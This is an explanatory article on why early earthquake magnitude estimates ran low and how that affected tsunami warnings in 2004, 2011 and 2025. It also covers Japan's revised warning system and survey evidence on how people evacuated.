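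The rest of the evening gives a rough idea of how long the last steps took. Harvard's 8.9 became available at 7:25 p.m. and, together with the Reuters story, convinced Weinstein that the whole ocean was in danger. The centre called Australia's weather bureau, which could alert its own coast and reported doing so by about 8:15, 50 minutes after the Harvard figure. To reach Madagascar and Mauritius, the centre went through the US State Department, which set up a conference call with the American embassies at 10:15, 170 minutes after the Harvard figure. By then the waves had crossed Mauritius and were close to Madagascar.

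If both delays had started 15 minutes after the earthquake, a country with a working alert system would have warned its coast at about 65 minutes, some 40 minutes before the first waves reached Thailand and Sri Lanka. Contact through embassies would have taken until 185 minutes, too late for the first waves on any of these coasts, though it might have helped slightly against later waves. An observer at Ahungalla, in southwestern Sri Lanka, timed the largest peak at about 10:10 local time, 191 minutes after the earthquake, according to LIRNEasia. Embassies would also have had to reach officials, who would then have had to warn people on the beaches.

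A working warning system might have made a correct magnitude less important. Under rules that the centre adopted for the Pacific in 2014, an undersea earthquake of magnitude 7.9 or more triggers a threat message to every coast that a tsunami could reach within three hours. Even the 8.0 would have met that threshold, and Thailand and Sri Lanka were within range. The centre missed its best chance to recognize the danger early in 2004 because of the low magnitude, but a correct one would probably have saved far fewer people than a way to pass on a warning.

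People on the island of Simeulue, close to the epicentre, escaped the tsunami without a magnitude estimate or a bulletin. IRIS reports that the 800 villagers of Langi had about eight minutes between the end of the shaking and the arrival of a ten-metre wave. Stories of a 1907 tsunami, handed down under the name *smong*, had taught them to run for high ground after strong shaking. The wave destroyed the village, but nobody there died.

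## Tohoku, 2011: magnitude 7.9 and the low tsunami forecast

At 14:46 on March 11, 2011, a fault ruptured under the sea about 130 kilometres off the northeast coast of Honshu, Japan's main island. The earthquake had a moment magnitude of 9.0, the largest that instruments have recorded in Japan. The tsunami caused most of the deaths. A year later, the official count was 16,278 dead and 2,994 missing, according to the Japan Meteorological Agency's *平成23年（2011年）東北地方太平洋沖地震調査報告* (2012).

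Unlike the countries around the Indian Ocean in 2004, Japan had a fast warning system, and the Japan Meteorological Agency issued its first tsunami warning three minutes after the earthquake. But the agency had estimated the magnitude at 7.9, so it forecast waves of 6 metres for Miyagi prefecture and 3 metres for Iwate and Fukushima. Waves of more than 8 metres reached all three prefectures.

### From shaking to a forecast height

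About 280 seismometers sent the agency data in real time. After a large earthquake, a computer system calculated the location and the fast magnitude, Mj, and searched a database for the simulated tsunami that best matched them. This gave the agency a wave height and arrival time for each of Japan's 66 coastal forecast regions. According to Ozaki's *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake* (2011), the database held more than 100,000 simulations. Running them in advance allowed the agency to issue a forecast within about three minutes.

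The agency set itself this target after 1993, when a tsunami reached the coast of Hokkaido before the warning did, according to its review of the 2011 warnings, *東北地方太平洋沖地震による津波被害を踏まえた津波警報の改善の方向性について* (2011). The agency added the simulations in 1999. By 2011 the forecast height was one of eight values, from 0.5 metres to "10 metres or more". A forecast of 3 metres or more put a region under a "major tsunami" warning, the highest grade.

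The steps after the first do not check the magnitude. If Mj levels off near 8, the search returns the simulated tsunami for a magnitude 8 earthquake, and the forecast heights level off too, however good the simulations are.

The agency had little reason from experience to worry about this. Its review compares forecast and observed heights for 33 events between April 1999 and June 2011. For earthquakes from the upper 6s to nearly 8, the observed wave hardly ever exceeded the forecast, because the agency deliberately forecast high. But those earthquakes were small enough for Mj to measure fairly well, so the good record did not show how the system would perform far above magnitude 8.

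### The forecasts and the waves

The times below come from the review and from the Japan Meteorological Agency's later brochure on the disaster. Heights are in metres.

| Time | Event | Miyagi | Iwate | Fukushima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:49–14:50 | First warning, from Mj 7.9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 14:59 | Agency reports a first wave of 0.2 m at Ofunato, Iwate | | | |
| About 15:01 | Staff find that they cannot calculate Mw | | | |
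| About 15:10 | A buoy off Iwate records a rapid rise | | | |
| 15:14 | Forecast raised | Over 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 15:26 | Tide gauge at Miyako, Iwate, goes off scale at 8.5 m | | | |
| 15:30–15:31 | Forecast raised again | Over 10 | Over 10 | Over 10 |
| About 15:40 | Agency obtains Mw 8.8 from stations abroad | | | |

According to Ozaki, the first large waves reached this coast at around 15:30, about 15 minutes after the forecast of over 10 metres for Miyagi. The same forecast for Iwate came five minutes after the gauge at Miyako had gone off scale. The agency raised or widened its warnings five more times, and by 3:20 the next morning a warning or advisory covered the entire coast of Japan.

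The next table compares the first forecast for each region with the highest level that a tide gauge there recorded. The gauge at Hachinohe is in Aomori, the prefecture north of Iwate.

| Gauge | First forecast for the region (m) | Highest recorded level (m) | Recorded level ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hachinohe, Aomori | 1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Miyako, Iwate | 3 | 8.5 or higher | At least 2.8 |
| Ofunato, Iwate | 3 | 8.0 or higher | At least 2.7 |
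| Ayukawa, Miyagi | 6 | 8.6 or higher | At least 1.4 |
| Soma, Fukushima | 3 | 9.3 or higher | At least 3.1 |

The agency normally expects wave heights within one region to range from half to twice the forecast. The errors in Aomori, Iwate and Fukushima were well outside this margin. The level recorded at Ayukawa was within it, but the true maximum may not have been.

The forecast of "over 10 metres" was also at a ceiling, since it was the highest of the eight available values. The word "over" showed that 10 metres was a minimum, not an estimate of the height.

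### The magnitude, the seismometers and the tide gauges

Mj was too low mainly because the scale levels off near magnitude 8, though haste may have contributed. Estimates of how long the fault took to break range from two and a half minutes to more than three, so the agency had to publish at about the moment the earthquake ended. According to Ozaki, the agency revised its Mj from 7.9 to 8.4 at 16:00. This suggests that more time and data could raise the estimate by about half a unit. The remaining gap of 0.6 units between 8.4 and 9.0 was due to the scale itself.

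An automatic system for warning of strong shaking had produced a slightly higher magnitude, 8.1, about 105 seconds after it detected the earthquake. The agency did not use this figure for the tsunami forecast because the estimated location was just outside the area where the system could locate earthquakes reliably. Using it would probably have improved the forecast only slightly, since, according to the review, this type of magnitude also cannot measure earthquakes far above 8.

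The agency had planned to correct Mj after about 15 minutes with a moment magnitude from broadband seismometers, which also record very slow waves. These instruments go out of range if the shaking is too strong, but in every earlier earthquake some stations in Japan had been far enough away to stay in range. This time the shaking clipped the records of almost all the stations.

The limit was in the sensors, so nobody could recover a better figure from the same instruments. The waves were weaker by the time they reached stations abroad, and records from those stations gave the Mw of 8.8, which was still somewhat low. Two days later the agency repeated the analysis with a wider range of wave periods and got 9.0.

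According to the review, an Mw of 8.8 would have produced a forecast of 10 metres or more for the whole coast from Aomori to Chiba, east of Tokyo. If the agency had obtained that figure on schedule, at about 15:01, it could have issued such a forecast 13 minutes earlier than it did for Miyagi and half an hour earlier for Iwate and Fukushima.

The agency's own documents give different times for when it determined the 8.8. The review and the brochure put it at about 15:40, some 50 minutes after the earthquake, while Ozaki, who worked at the agency, gives 17:30. The review lists 17:30 as the time of the press announcement, which explains most of the difference. The brochure says the agency postponed issuing the figure until 17:48 because updating the tsunami warnings came first. The earlier time is more plausible for the calculation itself, and according to the review, the Pacific Tsunami Warning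 Center in Hawaii sent its own 8.8 at 15:43. At either time, the first large waves had already arrived, and the agency had already raised its forecasts without the 8.8.

The tide gauges failed in another way. The tsunami flooded them, washed them away, or cut their power and data lines, and almost all the tsunami gauges on the Pacific coast from Aomori to Ibaraki stopped working. The last good reading before a gauge fails is still a lower bound on the highest wave, because the water had already reached that level, so the agency adds "or higher" to the figure. The bound can rise if more of the record is found. *The 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake; seismicity and tsunami* (Hayami, Nakata and colleagues, May 2011) gave "over 7.6 m" for Ayukawa, which the agency later raised to 8.6 m or higher.

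Tide gauge readings that are only lower bounds are a poor basis for ranking places, because their order depends partly on when each gauge failed. Soma's 9.3 metres is the highest level on any Japanese tide gauge since national tsunami warnings began in 1952. Ofunato's 8.0 metres is the lowest of the four readings marked "or higher", but marks left by the water near that gauge showed waves of up to 16 metres.

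The agency issued its low first forecast before the large waves arrived, so the loss of the gauges did not cause it. Ozaki reports that the loss later made it harder for the agency to decide when to change or cancel warnings, and that the agency had to rely mainly on the stations that had survived.

A very large earthquake makes all three failures more likely: the Mj scale levels off, nearby broadband seismometers go off scale, and the tsunami destroys coastal gauges. The agency had relied on Mw from these seismometers to correct Mj, but they are most likely to go off scale in the earthquakes for which Mj most needs correcting.

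### Why 7.9 looked right

A government research committee had expected an earthquake of about magnitude 7.5 off Miyagi, or about 8.0 if a neighbouring section of the fault nearer the ocean trench broke at the same time. The calculated location and the magnitude of 7.9 agreed well with the larger of these. Staff also saw no unusually strong slow waves in the records, and no sign that the shaking was still growing. They concluded that the expected earthquake had happened and that Mj had measured it properly.

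The agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. Suppose that, before the earthquake, a seismologist thinks a magnitude 8 is 99 times as likely as a magnitude 9. The odds after seeing the reading are

99 × P(Mj = 7.9 if the true magnitude is 8) / P(Mj = 7.9 if it is 9).

On a scale without a ceiling, a reading of 7.9 would be far more likely from an earthquake of about that size than from a magnitude 9, so it would practically rule out a 9. On a saturated scale, the two probabilities are much closer. If they are equal, the odds remain 99 to 1 against a 9, as they were before the measurement. The seismologist may still mistake the reading for evidence that the earthquake was the smaller one they expected.

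The same mistake was common outside the agency. Kawata (2013), in *東日本大震災と今後の津波避難対策*, writes that almost all disaster officials in Iwate, Miyagi and the city of Sendai also assumed that the expected Miyagi earthquake had come, and that the published magnitude and wave heights made them more certain. He adds that the shaking was not especially violent for a magnitude 9. People feel mainly fast vibrations, so their impressions may have been limited in much the same way as Mj.

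The ground motion contained signs of the earthquake's true size. The review compares records from 2011 with those from a magnitude 8.0 earthquake off Hokkaido in 2003. Waves with periods of a few seconds look much alike in the two earthquakes, but those with periods of around 200 seconds are clearly larger in 2011. The brochure shows that one method, which calculates ground movement from accelerometer records, would have given a magnitude of 8.8 within 140 seconds. The agency had been developing ways to judge quickly how far a rupture extended, because it was worried about several sections of fault breaking together off southern Japan, but these methods were not ready in March 2011.

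### A buoy corrected the forecast

The agency corrected its forecasts using data from buoys that the ports bureau of Japan's transport ministry had moored 10 to 20 kilometres offshore to measure waves and tides. Each buoy used GPS to track its own rise and fall. At about 15:10 a buoy off Kamaishi, in Iwate, recorded a rapid rise in sea level. Four minutes later the agency doubled its forecasts for Iwate and Fukushima and raised Miyagi's to over 10 metres.

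A buoy measures the tsunami directly, so its reading does not depend on the magnitude estimate. But a tsunami grows as it approaches the shore, so the agency had to estimate the coastal height from the height offshore. By 15:14 it had seen only a few minutes of the rise, and its new forecast of 6 metres for Iwate and Fukushima was still too low. It raised the forecast there to "over 10 metres" 16 minutes later.

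The method also can't work until the wave reaches the buoy. Ozaki reports that the buoys rose steeply about 5 to 10 minutes before large waves struck the coast, which leaves little time for anyone who has to walk to high ground.

Seabed pressure gauges further offshore than the buoys had detected the tsunami earlier. The agency was receiving their data in Tokyo by cable and monitoring them, but it had no established procedure for using them to calculate tsunami heights at the coast. The review estimates that such a procedure might have allowed a better warning about ten minutes sooner.

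### The magnitude that existed after ten minutes

In September 2011 the Asahi Shimbun reported that the agency had an accurate magnitude ten minutes after the earthquake but did not use it. The figure came from the agency's observatory at Matsushiro, in central Japan. According to Segawa, in *Correct magnitude of March 11 quake not used in tsunami warnings*, the observatory developed a method in 2001 for quickly calculating the magnitude of large overseas earthquakes from seismic data on the internet. It had sent the results to headquarters in Tokyo since 2005. It also calculated magnitudes for earthquakes in Japan, but only as a trial.

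On March 11 the method gave 8.9 after seven minutes, 9.0 after ten and 9.1 after 13. An official told the newspaper that the Matsushiro magnitude was not part of the agency's routine, so "we could not have used it even if we had been informed of it".

The full-unit gap between the 7.9, from a scale that saturates, and the 8.9, from a method that uses slower waves, was a reason to doubt the 7.9. Even if the 8.9 had been half a unit too high, the true magnitude would have been 8.4, which is above the range where Mj can be trusted. There was still a case for caution, because the slower-wave method has large margins of error and an agency that acts on untested figures will issue false alarms. Nobody could know at 14:53 that 8.9 was nearly right.

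The Matsushiro result could not have improved the first warning. But if the agency had acted on the magnitude of 9.0 at once, it could have forecast a tsunami of more than 10 metres for all three prefectures at about 15:00, half an hour before the large waves. In June 2011, before the newspaper published its report, the agency decided to include Matsushiro's figures when it assesses earthquakes in Japan.

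### What people heard and did

The brochure says that the low forecasts may have led some people to believe that the tsunami would not top the seawalls, and may have contributed to delays in evacuation. It says that the agency's announcement of 0.2 metres for Ofunato may have had much the same effect. That reading was correct and not saturated, but it came too early to indicate the size of the waves that followed. The sea there first drew back 0.2 metres, and the gauge later recorded a level at least 40 times as high.

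However, all three prefectures were under a major tsunami warning from 14:49. The low magnitude did not change the warning's grade or delay the national government, which convened its emergency team at 14:50. Anyone who obeyed the warning had about 40 minutes to leave, regardless of the forecast height. The effect of the low forecast therefore depends on how many people stayed or delayed leaving because of it.

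In July 2011, interviewers working for three government bodies questioned 870 survivors in shelters and temporary housing. Japan's Cabinet Office reported their answers in *平成23年東日本大震災における避難行動等に関する面接調査（住民）単純集計結果*. Before they evacuated, 42 percent had heard the major tsunami warning, 22 percent had heard a forecast height and only 3 percent had heard the height of the first observed wave. Power had failed in most places, and people relied mainly on municipal loudspeakers.

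Of the 189 people who heard a forecast height, 74 percent decided to evacuate and 23 percent thought there was no need. The answers from Iwate and Miyagi allow a rough comparison, because the first forecast for Miyagi was twice as high as the one for Iwate.

| | Iwate | Miyagi |
|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 3 m | 6 m |
| Saw no need to evacuate, among those who heard the major warning | 21% of 175 | 14% of 161 |
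| Saw no need to evacuate, among those who heard a forecast height | 31% of 93 | 15% of 82 |

In Iwate, people who had heard a forecast height were more likely to feel safe than those who had heard the warning, while in Miyagi there was hardly any difference, as one would expect if 3 metres sounded harmless and 6 metres did not. The result is more striking because more people in Iwate than in Miyagi had expected a tsunami when the shaking stopped. But the samples are small, and the two groups within each prefecture overlap. Seawalls may also have played a part. Of the 36 people in Iwate who heard the major warning and saw no need to leave, about seven trusted the walls to hold the water back, compared with one of 23 in Miyagi.

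Past forecasts made the low figure more reassuring, because the agency usually erred on the high side and people had learned to expect less than it announced. Kawata cites a transport ministry survey in which 38.6 percent of residents who knew of a 3-metre forecast expected a smaller wave. Discounting the forecast was reasonable for ordinary earthquakes, but this one was too low, so people who discounted it underestimated the tsunami even further.

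Among the 394 interviewees who had heard a warning, a forecast height or an observed height, 67 percent never learned that the agency had raised its forecast. The most common reason was that they were busy evacuating. Others said that the municipal loudspeakers had not announced the change, or that the power cut had shut off their televisions and radios. Even if the agency had had an accurate magnitude at 15:00, the same problems would have hindered its efforts to reach people.

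Few people blamed the forecast when interviewers asked them directly why they had delayed. Of the 361 who did not leave immediately, 2 percent said the forecast height had not been high, while 22 percent had gone home first and 21 percent had gone to look for relatives. Only one person mentioned the small first wave. The interviews give little support to the agency's concern about the 0.2-metre observation, since so few people had heard any observed height before leaving.

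A later, much larger survey suggests the same conclusion. The Cabinet Office's *東日本大震災時の地震・津波避難に関する住民アンケート調査* (2012) analysed answers from 11,400 people. Of the 1,267 who did not evacuate, 2.5 percent gave the low forecast as a reason, compared with 17 percent who did not know about the major warning and 21.5 percent who recalled that earlier earthquakes had brought no large tsunami. Many of the 1,267 were already on high ground or far from the water.

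The forecast heights also led people to leave. In the same survey, 15 percent of the 7,471 evacuees who answered, or about 1,100 people, said a high forecast had prompted them to go, while roughly 30 people stayed because the forecast was low. Some of the 1,100 may have heard only the raised figures. The comparison suggests that publishing a height did more good than harm among those who answered, but a correct height would presumably have prompted more of them to leave, and sooner.

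All these figures come from survivors, so they probably understate the harm. The Cabinet Office's companion analysis, *平成23年東日本大震災における避難行動等に関する面接調査（住民）分析結果*, divides the 870 interviewees by when they left. Among the 267 who evacuated after finishing another task, 1 percent cited the low forecast. Among the 94 who were still busy when the tsunami closed in, 6 percent cited it, and 28 percent had been swept away but survived. Because the reason was more common among people who came closer to dying, it may have been even more common among those who died.

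The nearest thing to evidence about what the victims did comes from their neighbours. For *東日本大震災時の地震・津波避難に関する集落ヒアリング調査* (2012), the Cabinet Office interviewed about 20 people in each of several coastal settlements. They said some victims had stayed because the 1960 tsunami from Chile had not come so far inland. Others had no car, were caught in traffic, went back for a dog or died helping people who could not walk. The forecast height had reassured some victims. The published findings give these as examples, without counts.

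## Tsunami warning after 2011 and the Kamchatka earthquake of 2025

On March 7, 2013, two years after the Tohoku earthquake, the Japan Meteorological Agency changed how it issues tsunami warnings when its fast magnitude, Mj, may be too low. It still aims to issue a first warning about three minutes after an earthquake. But if it suspects an underestimate, it now bases that warning on the largest earthquake it expects in the area, and describes the waves as "Huge" or "High" instead of giving a height in metres. The largest earthquake since then struck off Kamchatka, in the far east of Russia, in July 2025. The first magnitude estimates were again too low, by 0.8 to 1.9 units.

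### A first warning without numbers

Under the 2013 rule, the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) treats a doubtful JMA magnitude (Mj) near 8 as a lower bound. It can't get an upper bound from seismic waves that quickly, so it bases one on what it knows about the area's faults or uses a preset maximum magnitude. The warning's headline compares the coming tsunami to the one in 2011. About 15 minutes after the earthquake, the agency expects to have a moment magnitude (Mw) and some sea-level readings, and it then replaces the verbal description with heights in metres.

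The Japan Meteorological Agency makes its first tsunami forecast high because a later one may not reach people, for example if the power has failed. In interviews with survivors of the 2011 tsunami, two-thirds of those who had heard a warning or a wave height never learned that the agency had raised its forecast.

The agency also reduced the number of forecast heights from eight to five.

| Grade | Estimated height | Published height | Word used if the magnitude is doubtful |
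|---|---|---|---|
| Major tsunami warning | Over 10 m | Over 10 m | Huge |
| Major tsunami warning | 5–10 m | 10 m | Huge |
| Major tsunami warning | 3–5 m | 5 m | Huge |
| Tsunami warning | 1–3 m | 3 m | High |
| Tsunami advisory | 0.2–1 m | 1 m | None |

The agency publishes the top of each height range, so an estimate of 3.5 metres becomes "5 m". It has also stopped announcing the heights of small early waves, such as the 0.2 metres at Ofunato in 2011. While a major warning is in force, it reports any wave of up to 1 metre as "Currently Observing", because later waves may be higher.

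### Three checks on the fast magnitude

To apply the rule, the agency needs a sign within three minutes that Mj has levelled off. It has published three checks as examples.

One check uses accelerometers, which stay in range during shaking that would clip an ordinary seismometer. A computer adds up the acceleration over time to get velocity, adds up the velocity to get displacement, and estimates Mw from the displacement. With the 2011 records, this gives 8.8 within 140 seconds, early enough for the first warning. The weakness is that small errors grow quickly. A constant error a in the acceleration becomes an error of ½at² in the displacement after t seconds. With a = 0.001 metres per second squared, about a ten-thousandth of gravity, the error after 140 seconds is

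½ × 0.001 × 140² = 9.8 metres.

Analysts therefore have to filter out the slowest part of the signal, which also contains information about the largest earthquakes.

Another check measures the amplitude of waves with periods of 200 to 1,000 seconds, which distinguished the 2011 earthquake from the magnitude 8.0 earthquake off Hokkaido in 2003. But one cycle of a 200-second wave takes longer than the three minutes available, so the check gives only a rough estimate at first.

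The remaining check uses the size of the area that shook strongly. The shaking at any one place levels off in a great earthquake, but a longer fault shakes a longer stretch of country. The agency's maps mark about 700 kilometres for 2011 and 300 for 2003. If the seismic moment grows as the cube of the length, the 2011 moment was (700/300)³, or about 13 times, the 2003 moment. That is a difference of

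(2/3) × log10 13 ≈ 0.7

in magnitude, which added to 8.0 gives 8.7. This works poorly if most of the strongly shaken area is under the sea. It also fails for "tsunami earthquakes", which produce much larger tsunamis than their shaking suggests, as the one off Nicaragua did in 1992.

The checks can distinguish the magnitude 8 earthquake of 2003 from the magnitude 9 earthquake of 2011. Two earthquakes are too few to show how often the checks would raise a false alarm or miss a giant earthquake. The agency also accepts that even an accurate magnitude is a poor guide to the size of a tsunami caused by a tsunami earthquake or an undersea landslide.

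### Measurements for the second estimate

The checks help the agency decide whether to distrust Mj, but it still needs a better magnitude estimate for the update at 15 minutes. Most of Japan's broadband seismometers clipped in 2011, so the agency installed 80 that can record slow waves without clipping. It also moored three DART buoys off Tohoku, which relay readings from pressure gauges on the seabed, and gave its stations satellite links and up to 72 hours of emergency power.

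| Measurement | What it measures | When a result is available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismometers that don't clip | Fast and slow ground motion near the fault | About 15 minutes, for Mw | Covers only earthquakes near the network |
| Seabed pressure gauges | The weight of the water above, which changes as a tsunami passes | When the wave reaches the gauge | Often too late for the nearest coast |
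| W phase | Very slow ground motion, at periods of roughly 100 to 1,000 seconds | Tens of minutes, when stations are distant | Needs enough unclipped records |
| Satellite positioning | Lasting displacement of the ground | Minutes, if data arrive in real time | Insensitive to slip far from land |

The W phase is useful because it arrives early, with the body waves and ahead of the large surface waves that seismologists would otherwise need to measure such long periods. The USGS uses it to calculate the magnitude it labels Mww.

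Satellite positioning avoids both clipping and magnitude-scale saturation because a receiver can track ground movement however large it is. In a reconstruction of the 2004 Sumatra earthquake, 15 minutes of this data gave a magnitude of 9.0. However, the stations have to be close to the fault, and those on land are usually all on one side of it.

### The first two hours after the Kamchatka earthquake

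The earthquake began at 23:24 UTC on July 29, 2025, or 8:24 the next morning in Japan. In *The July 29, 2025 Kamchatka Earthquake, MW 8.9*, Chebrov, Matveenko and colleagues (2026) report that the fault broke over about 580 kilometres, from north to south-west, in 224 seconds. Their institution, the Kamchatka branch of Russia's Geophysical Survey, puts the moment magnitude at 8.9. The USGS puts it at 8.8, which makes the earthquake the sixth-largest recorded by instruments. It broke roughly the same stretch of fault as an earthquake of about magnitude 9.0 in 1952, which Williamson (2025) associates with an estimated 10,000 casualties, mostly from the tsunami.

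The Russian times in the table come from *TSUNAMI 30.07.2025 KAMCHATKA*, a timeline by the regional warning centre. The times for the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii come from *PTWC Response as a PTWS TSP* and *PTWC Response as a US TWC*, both by its director, McCreery. The Japanese times come from the Japan Meteorological Agency's *2025年７月30日 ロシア、カムチャツカ半島東方沖の地震* (2025).

| Time after the rupture began | Agency | Magnitude | Action |
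|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 min | Russian agencies in Kamchatka | Ms 7.0 | Tsunami warning |
| 10 min | Pacific centre | 8.0 | Threat message for Russia and Japan, watch for Hawaii |
| 12 min | Japan | 8.0, from the Pacific centre | Advisory |
| 52 min | Pacific centre | 8.7 | First forecast of wave heights, for the north-west Pacific |
| 75 min | Japan | 8.7, from the Pacific centre | Advisory raised to a warning on much of the Pacific coast |
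| 78 min | Pacific centre | – | Warning for Hawaii |
| 103 min | Pacific centre | – | Forecast for the whole Pacific |
| 7 h | Pacific centre | 8.8, from USGS | Forecast unchanged |

The USGS's initial magnitude estimate was also 8.0. Its notice *2025-07-29 23:24:50 UPDATED* (2025), which a USGS seismologist had reviewed, still gave that figure. A later notice raised it to 8.7.

From 8.0 to 8.8, the seismic moment grows about 16-fold. From 7.0 to 8.8, it grows about 500-fold.

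### Why the first magnitudes were low

The Russian figure of 7.0 had several causes. Chebrov reports in *The Kamchatka Earthquake of 2025, M8.8* that the shaking exceeded the range of the velocimeters, the seismometers the staff normally use, up to 15 degrees (about 1,700 kilometres) away. The operators noticed this while their own building was shaking and switched to accelerometers. Some of those had stopped too, which left recordings from eight stations. Chebrov adds that the staff made the estimate before the rupture was complete.

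With far more data, the Geophysical Survey later obtained an Ms of 8.2, which is 1.2 units above the first estimate. The Kamchatka branch's Mw is 0.7 units higher still. Saturation of the Ms scale therefore explains about 0.7 of the 1.9-unit error, and incomplete early data explain most of the rest. Clipping contributed mainly by reducing the number of usable stations.

The effect of the scales is easiest to see in the final USGS figures, which Chebrov and colleagues list:

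| Scale | Stations | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| mb, short body waves | 1,147 | 7.0 |
| Ms, 20-second surface waves | 629 | 8.0 |
| Mww, from the W phase | 303 | 8.8 |

The scale with the most stations has the largest error. Averaging over more stations removes random differences between them, but it can't recover growth in the earthquake's size that waves at that period don't show. *Prediction of the Kamchatka July 29, 2025, earthquake* (2026) shows an even lower limit in data from the centre that monitors the nuclear test ban, whose body-wave magnitudes for the region go no higher than 6.3.

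The Pacific centre's 8.0 is harder to explain. It more likely came from Mwp, the fast method that had also given 8.0 for Sumatra in 2004, than from Ms. If so, the rupture was again too long for the method. The final Ms was also 8.0, but the early figure probably wasn't an Ms, because the 20-second waves used to measure Ms travel at about 3.5 kilometres per second. In the ten minutes before the message, they could have reached only stations within about 2,000 kilometres.

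A shortage of nearby data may also have contributed to the early underestimate. *Rapid characterization of the 2025 Mw 8.8 Kamchatka, Russia earthquake* (Yin, Allstadt and colleagues, 2026) reports that distant stations recorded the earthquake well but few publicly available records came from near the source. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center's *TSUNAMI MESSAGE NUMBER 1* (2025) put the depth at 74 kilometres, about twice the later USGS figure of 35 kilometres, which is consistent with poor early data.

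Saturation and a shortage of data do not explain all of the delay that followed. Chebrov writes that a USGS moment magnitude became available after 15 to 20 minutes. He gives it as 8.8, but it was probably 8.7 at that point, because the USGS notices went from 8.0 to 8.7. The Pacific centre issued its next message at 52 minutes, when it had its own W-phase solution and a forecast of wave heights. Japan raised its warning 23 minutes later. If Chebrov's rounded times are right, a nearly correct magnitude was available almost an hour before Japan acted on one, so part of the delay came from procedure. The magnitude estimate still came much faster than in 2004, when it took more than four hours to get a figure near 9.

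### Warnings that did not need the right magnitude

The error of 1.9 units did not change the grade of warning in Kamchatka. Local rules treat any offshore earthquake with an Ms of 7.0 or more as capable of causing a tsunami. Chebrov describes the response as an "unconditional tsunami alarm" for the entire Kamchatka coast. Staff processed the data and notified the authorities within seven minutes.

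The first waves, 3 to 4 metres high, reached the Vodopadnaya weather station 32 minutes after the warning. In Severo-Kurilsk, a town on an island south of the peninsula, people moved into the hills before the water flooded the port. Further north, on the almost uninhabited south-eastern coast of Kamchatka, the tsunami rose more than 15 metres, but nobody in the region died.

But the estimate of 7.0 was exactly at the threshold, so a slightly lower estimate would have fallen below it. Chebrov also credits luck. The earthquake struck during working hours, opposite the best-equipped part of the monitoring network, and the tsunami was unusually low at a beach near Petropavlovsk-Kamchatsky that is popular with tourists and has no warning system. He adds that the earthquake revealed shortcomings in the public warning system, and that a stronger earthquake could have caused significant casualties.

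The Pacific centre had a similarly small margin, because its first estimate was 8.0 and its threshold for alerting coasts up to three hours away is 7.9. (IOC's *PTWS Post-event Brief* (2025), from the UN body that coordinates the system, says that the first message covered coasts in Russia and Japan within 300 kilometres. That is probably a mistake, because Japan is much further away.)

The low magnitude did affect the forecast heights. The Japan Meteorological Agency also runs an advisory centre for the north-west Pacific, whose bulletins Nishimae (2025), in *NWPTAC Responses to the Earthquake originated 29 July 2025*, compared place by place. The first, based on 8.0, gave heights for only five of the 45 places that appeared in the third. For Severo-Kurilsk, the forecasts were:

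| Bulletin | Time after the rupture began | Basis | Forecast height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 min | Stored simulations, magnitude 8.0 | 0.3–1 m |
| 2 | 84 min | Stored simulations, magnitude 8.7 | 1–3 m |
| 3 | 115 min | New simulation, magnitude 8.7 | 5–10 m |

Correcting the magnitude raised the forecast by one or two classes. The new simulation kept the same magnitude but used a USGS solution that also estimated the centre and orientation of the slip, and this raised the forecast further. The town is about 360 kilometres from the epicentre but close to the southern end of the rupture. As in 2004, the epicentre was at one end of a long fault, so a tsunami model centred on it would have put the source too far from the town.

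AFP's *Japan warns of tsunami waves up to 1m after quake* (2025) reported that Japan's 8:37 advisory forecast waves of up to 1 metre, arriving from 10:00. The highest wave, at Kuji in Iwate, was 1.4 metres, so the advisory was one class too low. The later warning was correct, but it came only 20 minutes before the earliest expected arrival.

Japan did not use the "Huge" and "High" wording. The agency had taken the magnitude of 8.0 from Hawaii. Its own checks work best for earthquakes near its stations, and the strongest shaking in Japan was only 2 on a scale that goes up to 7. It could still have applied the same reasoning, because an early magnitude of 8.0 from a fault that had produced a 9.0 in 1952 was a reason to suspect an underestimate. A warning on that basis could have gone out 63 minutes earlier.

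### How the newer measurements performed

The seabed gauges gave the clearest confirmation. The one nearest to Kamchatka recorded an amplitude of 0.9 metres, the second-largest that such a gauge has ever measured, according to the National Weather Service's *29 July 2025, Mw 8.8, Kamchatka Peninsula, Russia Tsunami*. The largest, about 1.9 metres, was in 2011. NOAA reports that a source of magnitude 8.7 best fitted the record, and that two more gauges recorded the wave within an hour of the earthquake. The final model of the source, based on all three readings, was ready about 1.5 hours after the earthquake. This was well before the tsunami reached Hawaii, at 5 hours and 45 minutes, but far too late to warn Kamchatka.

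Offshore gauges can detect a tsunami long before it reaches a coast far from the earthquake. *Observations and modelling of the Kamchatka tsunami* (Rabinovich, Tsukanova and colleagues, 2026) found that the wave reached gauges off western Canada 60 to 70 minutes before it reached Vancouver Island.

The W-phase solutions got the magnitude nearly right, but the forecast that best matched the gauges assumed the wrong earthquake mechanism, meaning the wrong fault orientation or direction of slip. McCreery lists this among the problems. A good fit at a few deep-water gauges therefore doesn't prove that the earthquake model is correct, and forecasts for other coasts could still be wrong.

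Satellite positioning showed that one station in southern Kamchatka had moved 1.5 metres east and 1.3 metres south, almost 2 metres in total. Chebrov and colleagues calculated a magnitude of 8.7 from the ten most suitable stations, but they used daily positions, so their estimate came too late for the first warnings. Another group is building a model from records taken once a second, which is closer to what a warning centre would need.

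Even the careful published estimates still differ, with moments from 1.6 to 2.9 × 10²² newton-metres and magnitudes from 8.7 to 8.9. The two largest aftershocks of 2025, magnitude 7.4 on September 13 and 7.8 on September 18, were too small to test whether agencies would now recognize a giant earthquake sooner.

### The cost of assuming the worst

The main objection to warning for the largest possible earthquake is that most suspected giant earthquakes will turn out smaller. People then evacuate unnecessarily and may ignore the next warning.

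After the 2025 Kamchatka earthquake, evacuation orders in Japan covered more than 1.9 million people (Kim, 2025), and Chile evacuated about 1.4 million (Inquirer, 2025). Japan kept parts of its coast under a warning for 11 hours and lifted the last advisory almost 32 hours after the first. Japan had one death and 12 injuries, but the official table does not show how many happened during evacuation.

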